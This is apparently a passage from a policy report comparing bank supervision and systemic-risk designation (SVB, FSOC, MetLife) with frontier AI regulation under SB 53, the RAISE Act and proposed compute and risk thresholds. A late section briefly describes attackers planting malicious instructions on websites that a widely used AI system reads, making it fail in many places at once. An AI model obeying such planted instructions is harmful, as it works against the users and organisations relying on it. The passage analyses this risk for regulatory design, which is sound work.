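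Outside pressure also tends to make supervisors more lenient. A bank can complain to their superiors or to Congress when they ask too much of it, but the public rarely learns when they ask too little. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

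The evidence is clearly biased, as Tarullo acknowledges, because outsiders usually see confidential supervision only after a bank has failed. By then any delay looks like a mistake, and the failures that supervisors prevented remain unseen. Studies of larger samples of banks generally suggest that supervision makes them safer. But the Federal Reserve had found the same weakness after the 2008 crisis, when a review concluded that supervisors identified deficiencies but did not always demand quick correction. Together, these findings support Tarullo's narrower conclusion that supervision helps but is not reliable enough for the role it has been given.

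US agencies have since reduced bank supervision. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. That month the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, proposed concentrating on practices likely to cause material financial harm. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for examinations that compare several banks. Tarullo agrees with the new leadership that examiners sometimes focus too much on procedure, but he thinks their remedy is badly misguided, because a flawed risk model counts as only a procedural weakness until it causes losses.

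The Federal Reserve changed its rating rules in November 2025 so that a large banking group can count as "well managed" despite a deficient rating for governance and controls, if its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had that combination of ratings in August 2022, seven months before it failed.

### Risk frameworks for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it handles risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It must also send the state regular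 summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

Both laws let the developer decide most of what its framework contains. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, but it does not set an acceptable probability of one. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. It must describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but it need not appoint a chief risk officer, create a board risk committee or hire an outside assessor. No official has to approve the framework before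 the developer relies on it.

A developer that fails its own test could move the threshold, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed their assumptions. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, a safeguard the bank's depositors lacked. This would expose a relaxed threshold, but perhaps not a change in how staff run or score a test whose description stays the same. To catch that, someone inside or outside the company would need access to the results and the authority to object.

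### Looking for an AI capital ratio

Such a person would still need something to compare the results with, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a frontier model is. Existing measures mostly track capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and tests on a single scale by assuming that a model's score rises roughly in line with its ability, except on tests so hard that the model scores zero or so easy that it gets everything right. A perfect score then shows only that the model's ability is above the range the test can measure.

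METR had a similar problem when it estimated the length of the tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Because the model solved some of METR's hardest problems, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is roughly as imprecise as knowing only that a bank's capital ratio is between 1% and 13%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no company has solved alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on successive limits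 to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

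Like a capital ratio, perplexity is a number that officials could check in place of a risk they can't observe. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A model trained this way can become much better at writing software without becoming better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. Banks similarly got around the first capital rules by writing loan commitments that lasted just under a year.

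The capital ratio's main virtue is that capital absorbs losses, so even a crude requirement gives depositors some protection if the bank's accounts are roughly right. A low perplexity provides no protection and does not show whether a developer's safeguards work. In the OpenAI proposal, perplexity would work more like the $100 billion threshold that brought Silicon Valley Bank under stricter rules. Officials could use it to decide when to demand proof of safety, but they would need another way to judge that proof.

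### Staff who talk to outsiders

Employees may know that a test is misleading long before any official does. Federal law bars insured banks from firing or penalizing employees for telling a federal banking agency or the attorney general about a possible violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to the public. Employees have two years to sue, and a court can order the bank to reinstate them and pay damages.

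SB 53 gives narrower protection to AI developers' staff who work on serious safety risks. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the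 company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not settle which side is right, but they show a gap in the law. METR is a private evaluator, and neither the federal banking statute nor SB 53's whistleblower section expressly protects disclosures to one. Bank employees can take their concerns to an examiner with a legal right to the bank's records. If governments want to rely on private evaluators for the same purpose, they will have to specify what a developer's staff may tell evaluators and protect staff who make those disclosures.

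## Designating systemically important firms: the FSOC, MetLife and AI thresholds

Silicon Valley Bank's parent came under stricter rules because its assets had passed $100 billion. Insurers, fund managers and other nonbank financial firms have no such threshold. The Federal Reserve supervises them only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, votes to designate them. A designated firm is called a systemically important financial institution (SIFI), meaning one whose distress or activities could threaten the financial system. Congress created the Council in the Dodd-Frank Act after distress at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG had deepened the 2008 crisis.

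### How the Council designates a firm

The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. To designate a firm, section 113 of the act requires the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) notes that each agency head votes alone, even when a commission runs the agency.

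The act gives two grounds for designation. The distress ground applies if serious financial trouble at the firm could threaten US financial stability. The activities ground applies if the nature, size, concentration or interconnectedness of the firm's activities could pose such a threat, even if the firm is not in trouble. The Council must consider eleven factors, including the firm's borrowing, its dealings with other large firms, its importance as a lender, its reliance on short-term funding and any other risk-related factor the Council thinks appropriate.

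The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm and sets enhanced standards for it in areas such as capital, liquidity and risk management. The firm must also write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without badly disrupting the financial system. The plan identifies, for instance, which subsidiaries a buyer could take over and which services other firms could not do without.

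Dodd-Frank's enhanced standards apply automatically to large bank holding companies, the parents of banking groups, without a Council vote. The threshold was originally $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply standards from $100 billion. A size test is quick and predictable, but a company may be able to avoid it by reorganizing. Congress anticipated one way of doing so by providing that if a large group that had taken bailout money in the crisis gave up its holding company, it would be treated as a designated SIFI. Zions Bank gave up its holding company in 2018, but persuaded the Council that it posed no systemic risk.

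### Four firms in, four firms out

The Council has designated four firms, all on the distress ground. It designated AIG and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. By late 2018, none of the four was still a SIFI.

The Council rescinded GE Capital's designation in June 2016, after General Electric had shrunk the company by selling most of its lending businesses. It released AIG in September 2017, after AIG had cut its debts, derivatives and securities lending. Prudential was no smaller when the Council released it in October 2018, but the Council's view of how much damage Prudential's failure would do had changed, and this was the main difference. MetLife challenged its designation in court and won.

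The possibility of losing its designation gives a firm a reason to become safer, as GE Capital did. The Congressional Research Service says new Council members may also reverse a designation for reasons unrelated to the firm. Designation did not quickly bring new standards into force. The Federal Reserve finished standards for GE Capital in 2015 but never got beyond proposals for the insurers.

### What the court found missing in MetLife's case

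The Council had reasoned that if MetLife got into serious trouble, its creditors and trading partners would lose money, and its customers might cash in policies, forcing it to sell assets quickly. In *MetLife v. FSOC* (March 2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation as arbitrary.

Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without admitting it. In the guidance, the Council had said it would examine how vulnerable a company was to distress, using factors such as its borrowing and existing regulation. For MetLife, it assumed the distress and considered its effects. The guidance also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The Council had described who was exposed to MetLife but had not estimated what they would lose or explained how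 those losses would destabilize markets.

The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Judge Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision holding that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must give some attention to cost.

An agency that wants to act before harm occurs faces the same demands. Suppose regulation costs a firm and its customers $300 million a year and prevents a failure that would cost the economy $500 billion. If the yearly chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $500 million a year and the regulation is worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is only $50 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small with enough confidence to choose between the two figures. An AI regulator trying to estimate the chance that someone will steal a model and use it in an attack would have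 even less experience to draw on.

But the decision left room for precaution. Judge Collyer did not require proof that MetLife was likely to fail, and two of her objections depended on promises the Council had made in its own guidance. An AI agency could avoid those objections by promising less, and Congress could specify how the agency should treat costs and remote dangers. The agency would still have to explain, step by step, how the firm could cause the harm and roughly how large it would be. The ruling is also only one district judge's. The government dropped its appeal after the Trump administration took office, so no higher court decided the matter.

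### Designate the firm or regulate the activity

The Council has since rewritten its guidance with each change of party in the White House. In 2019 it decided to deal with risky activities first and designate a firm only as a last resort, after weighing costs and benefits and assessing how likely the firm was to fall into distress. In 2023 it dropped all of these conditions. It argued that under the distress ground it must already assume the firm is in distress and consider only what would follow.

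In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring the 2019 approach. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would require a threat of "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", whereas the 2023 test requires only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The Council would also start treating regulations that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to stability. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) highlights a new "off-ramp" that would normally give a firm or its existing regulators 180 days to fix a problem before the Council began an in-depth review.

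The proposal does not appear to be final. In July the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Readout* (2026) of a Council meeting said that work on the guidance would continue. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a report of the September meeting, does not mention the guidance, and no final version had appeared by early December. The 2023 guidance therefore still applies, though American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has not designated a firm in over a decade.

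The case for starting with activities is partly about fairness. If the Council designates one insurer, that insurer's competitors can sell the same products without the extra costs. A rule about the product binds every firm that sells it, and can address a risk spread across hundreds of firms, none of which is systemically important on its own. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the fund industry, whose members have an interest in avoiding designation.

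The law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the earlier version of this policy in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argue that regulating entities and regulating activities complement each other and that neither can replace the other. AIG illustrates why, because two of its businesses needed cash at the same time in September 2008. One had sold insurance-like contracts on mortgage securities, and the other had lent out the bonds of AIG's life insurers and invested the cash it received in mortgages. Separate rules for each business might have made both safer, but someone also had to assess whether AIG could survive trouble in both at once.

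The professors also point out that US financial regulation is too fragmented for the activities approach to work well. The Council can only recommend that another agency write rules for an activity, and it has used this formal power once, for money market funds in 2012. The 2026 proposal would have the Council write to the responsible agency and ask for a plan, but the agency could still decline to act.

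Because the Council cannot impose rules on activities, it is hard to defend using designation only as a last resort. If it could, waiting to see whether the rules worked would make sense. As things stand, a firm could remain outside federal supervision while agencies corresponded. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) names insurers, mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms as companies that might escape supervision.

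### AI thresholds applied to three invented firms

Existing AI laws and most proposals use automatic thresholds, as banking does. The $1 billion research-spending test in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts either last year's spending or the current year's plans. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act also combines compute with revenue.

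Anthropic (2026) proposed a third version in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. The law would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the spending test would cover a company funded by investors rather than revenue. Under SB 53, a company with $3 billion to spend and no customers would be exempt from most of the duties.

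Three hypothetical firms earn all their revenue from AI. The first is a large developer. The second is a startup that has built a strong model cheaply, partly by learning from other companies' models. The third is a group that has divided its work equally among three subsidiaries, one of which trained the group's best model.

| | Large developer | Startup | Divided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
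| Yearly revenue | $4 billion | $30 million | $750 million ($250 million each) |
| Yearly AI research spending | $6 billion | $80 million | $1.8 billion ($600 million each) |
| Covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's text? | Yes | No | Only if courts combine the subsidiaries |
| Under SB 53's full duties? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covered by Anthropic's proposal? | Yes | No | Unclear |

A company gains nothing by dividing itself into subsidiaries under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which defines affiliates as companies under common control and counts their revenues together. Ball and Ramakrishnan include no such clause in their sample text. They think that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier, but their text would depend on courts to combine the subsidiaries. Anthropic's scope provisions do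 not deal with affiliates either, but a legislature could easily add California's definition. Even under that definition, two independently owned companies that shared research costs under a contract would count separately.

A developer can also report less compute by counting less of its work as training. Suppose it uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the final run of a model, 0.2 × 10^26 on abandoned versions, and 0.3 × 10^26 on a larger model whose answers it uses as training data. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, but under rules that cover only the final run, the developer would count just 0.8 × 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including all three, because narrower definitions would let developers hide much of the process from regulators.

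No accounting rule would bring the startup within scope, because it earns and spends far too little, although it passes Anthropic's compute test. If it had used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would face only the lighter duties that SB 53 imposes on every frontier developer. Lawmakers intend this exemption to spare small companies the cost of compliance. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and instead asked a state department for yearly recommendations.

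### What case-by-case designation would add

An agency with a power like the Council's could designate the startup on the basis of its model. The European Union's AI Act already works similarly for models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold. Anthropic proposes that an agency review its criteria at least once a year, which would help if many small developers became dangerous but would be a clumsy way to reach just one.

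An agency would have to find an AI startup before it could designate it. Banks and insurers file accounts with a regulator long before anyone considers them systemically important, but a small AI company may tell the government nothing. The agency would therefore probably need the power to request test results from companies it had not yet designated.

The Council's procedures would also be slow for AI. A firm would spend six months on the off-ramp before any in-depth review or lawsuit, and MetLife's case took another 15 months after designation. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-sized o1 at mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. A startup might have replaced the model at issue before the agency decided. Provisional duties, such as securing the model's weights while the case continued, would reduce the danger, but they would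 also burden a company that might turn out to be harmless.

A veto like the Treasury Secretary's would expose designation to politics, and a company might reasonably fear that officials would use designation to punish a critic. Published criteria offer some protection, as MetLife won its case largely by holding the Council to its own guidance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on "unspecified criteria". A developer would have much less to argue from in court under such criteria.

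A sensible compromise would apply automatic thresholds to most companies, as the bank rules do, and use the Council's method of individual designation for exceptions. The thresholds would cover the large developer and the divided group without anyone having to prove that either was dangerous. The agency could designate the startup individually. It could then spend its time on a few difficult cases instead of defending a decision about every company.

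### A developer that fails and a developer that does harm

"Systemically important" could mean two things for an AI company, and each calls for different remedies. The company's insolvency might damage the economy, or its systems might cause widespread harm while it was solvent and profitable.

Insolvency is the danger closest to the one Dodd-Frank addresses. If lenders believe the government will rescue a firm because it is too big to fail, they charge it less interest. A firm that owes $40 billion and pays half a percentage point less saves $200 million a year, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals and a reason to borrow more. One of the Council's statutory purposes is to end such expectations, and under its 2026 proposal it would count the loss of this subsidy as a benefit of designation. But lenders may take an official list of important firms as a guide to which ones the government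 would rescue.

A large AI developer's collapse could hurt its lenders, the owners of data centres built for it and businesses that depend on its models. The Council discussed AI's implications for capital markets at its July 2026 meeting, but it cannot designate a typical developer unless Congress passes a new law. Section 113 applies only to companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities.

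Such a law could borrow the resolution plan. An AI developer's plan might explain how customers would keep their service for a few months if the company failed, and who would look after the model weights. A bankruptcy court normally tries to sell a company's property for the best price to repay creditors, and the highest bidder for a dangerous model might be someone who should not have it.

More capital would do little to stop a solvent developer's systems from causing harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies, which an attacker could cause to fail in many places at once by planting malicious instructions on websites it reads. This could happen even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own. The closest ground for designation in section 113 is the one based on a firm's activities, which the Council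 has never used.

Mehta's July 2026 proposal mostly concerns this kind of harm. He would start with a voluntary programme for models that companies use internally, and it might later become law. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialist teams with prepared plans. Developers would also have to apply safeguards in proportion to each model's risk, just as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans.

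One of Mehta's measures, effective compute-at-risk, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.1, scores 2 × 10^25. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.8, its score increases eightfold with no further training. A higher score would require more testing, tighter restrictions on the model's tools or a slower release. He would also count the hours experts spend trying to break the model's safeguards, giving less weight to testers with limited access. In his illustrative weights, an hour with only public access counts for a fifth of an hour with full access.

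Developers would have a reason to score their own AI models generously. Banks have done much the same with their internal risk models, so international rules now limit how much they can gain from it. If a bank's own model puts its risk-weighted assets at $600 billion and the standard method gives $1,000 billion, the bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or $725 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and the publication of both scores.

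This would not fix another weakness in Mehta's measure, which is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, the autonomy scores would stay the same even though the industry had become riskier. Mehta partly makes up for this by also tracking results on dangerous-capability tests and standard tasks. An absolute scale would be safer for a macroprudential regulator.

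The more persuasive part of the proposal is monitoring across companies. The clearinghouse would raise an alarm if, for instance, the same method defeated safeguards at two developers in the same reporting period. It would also track what developers have in common, such as cloud providers, training data and software tools. Requirements would tighten when capabilities advanced quickly across the industry and relax when progress slowed. Mehta concedes that most of the necessary measurements do not exist yet and that banking regulators took decades to develop theirs.

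He also adapts the living will into a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. By preparing one, the company would learn which of its own systems depend on the model before it had to shut the model down quickly. Such planning matters more for AI than for banks, because a central bank can lend to the banking system in a panic, but no institution could do the equivalent once a harmful AI system had spread.

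Mehta worries that a government could use the clearinghouse to spy on developers or punish those out of favour. He would keep weights and user data out of the reports, let companies challenge a designation in court as MetLife did, and make the system expire unless the legislature renewed it.
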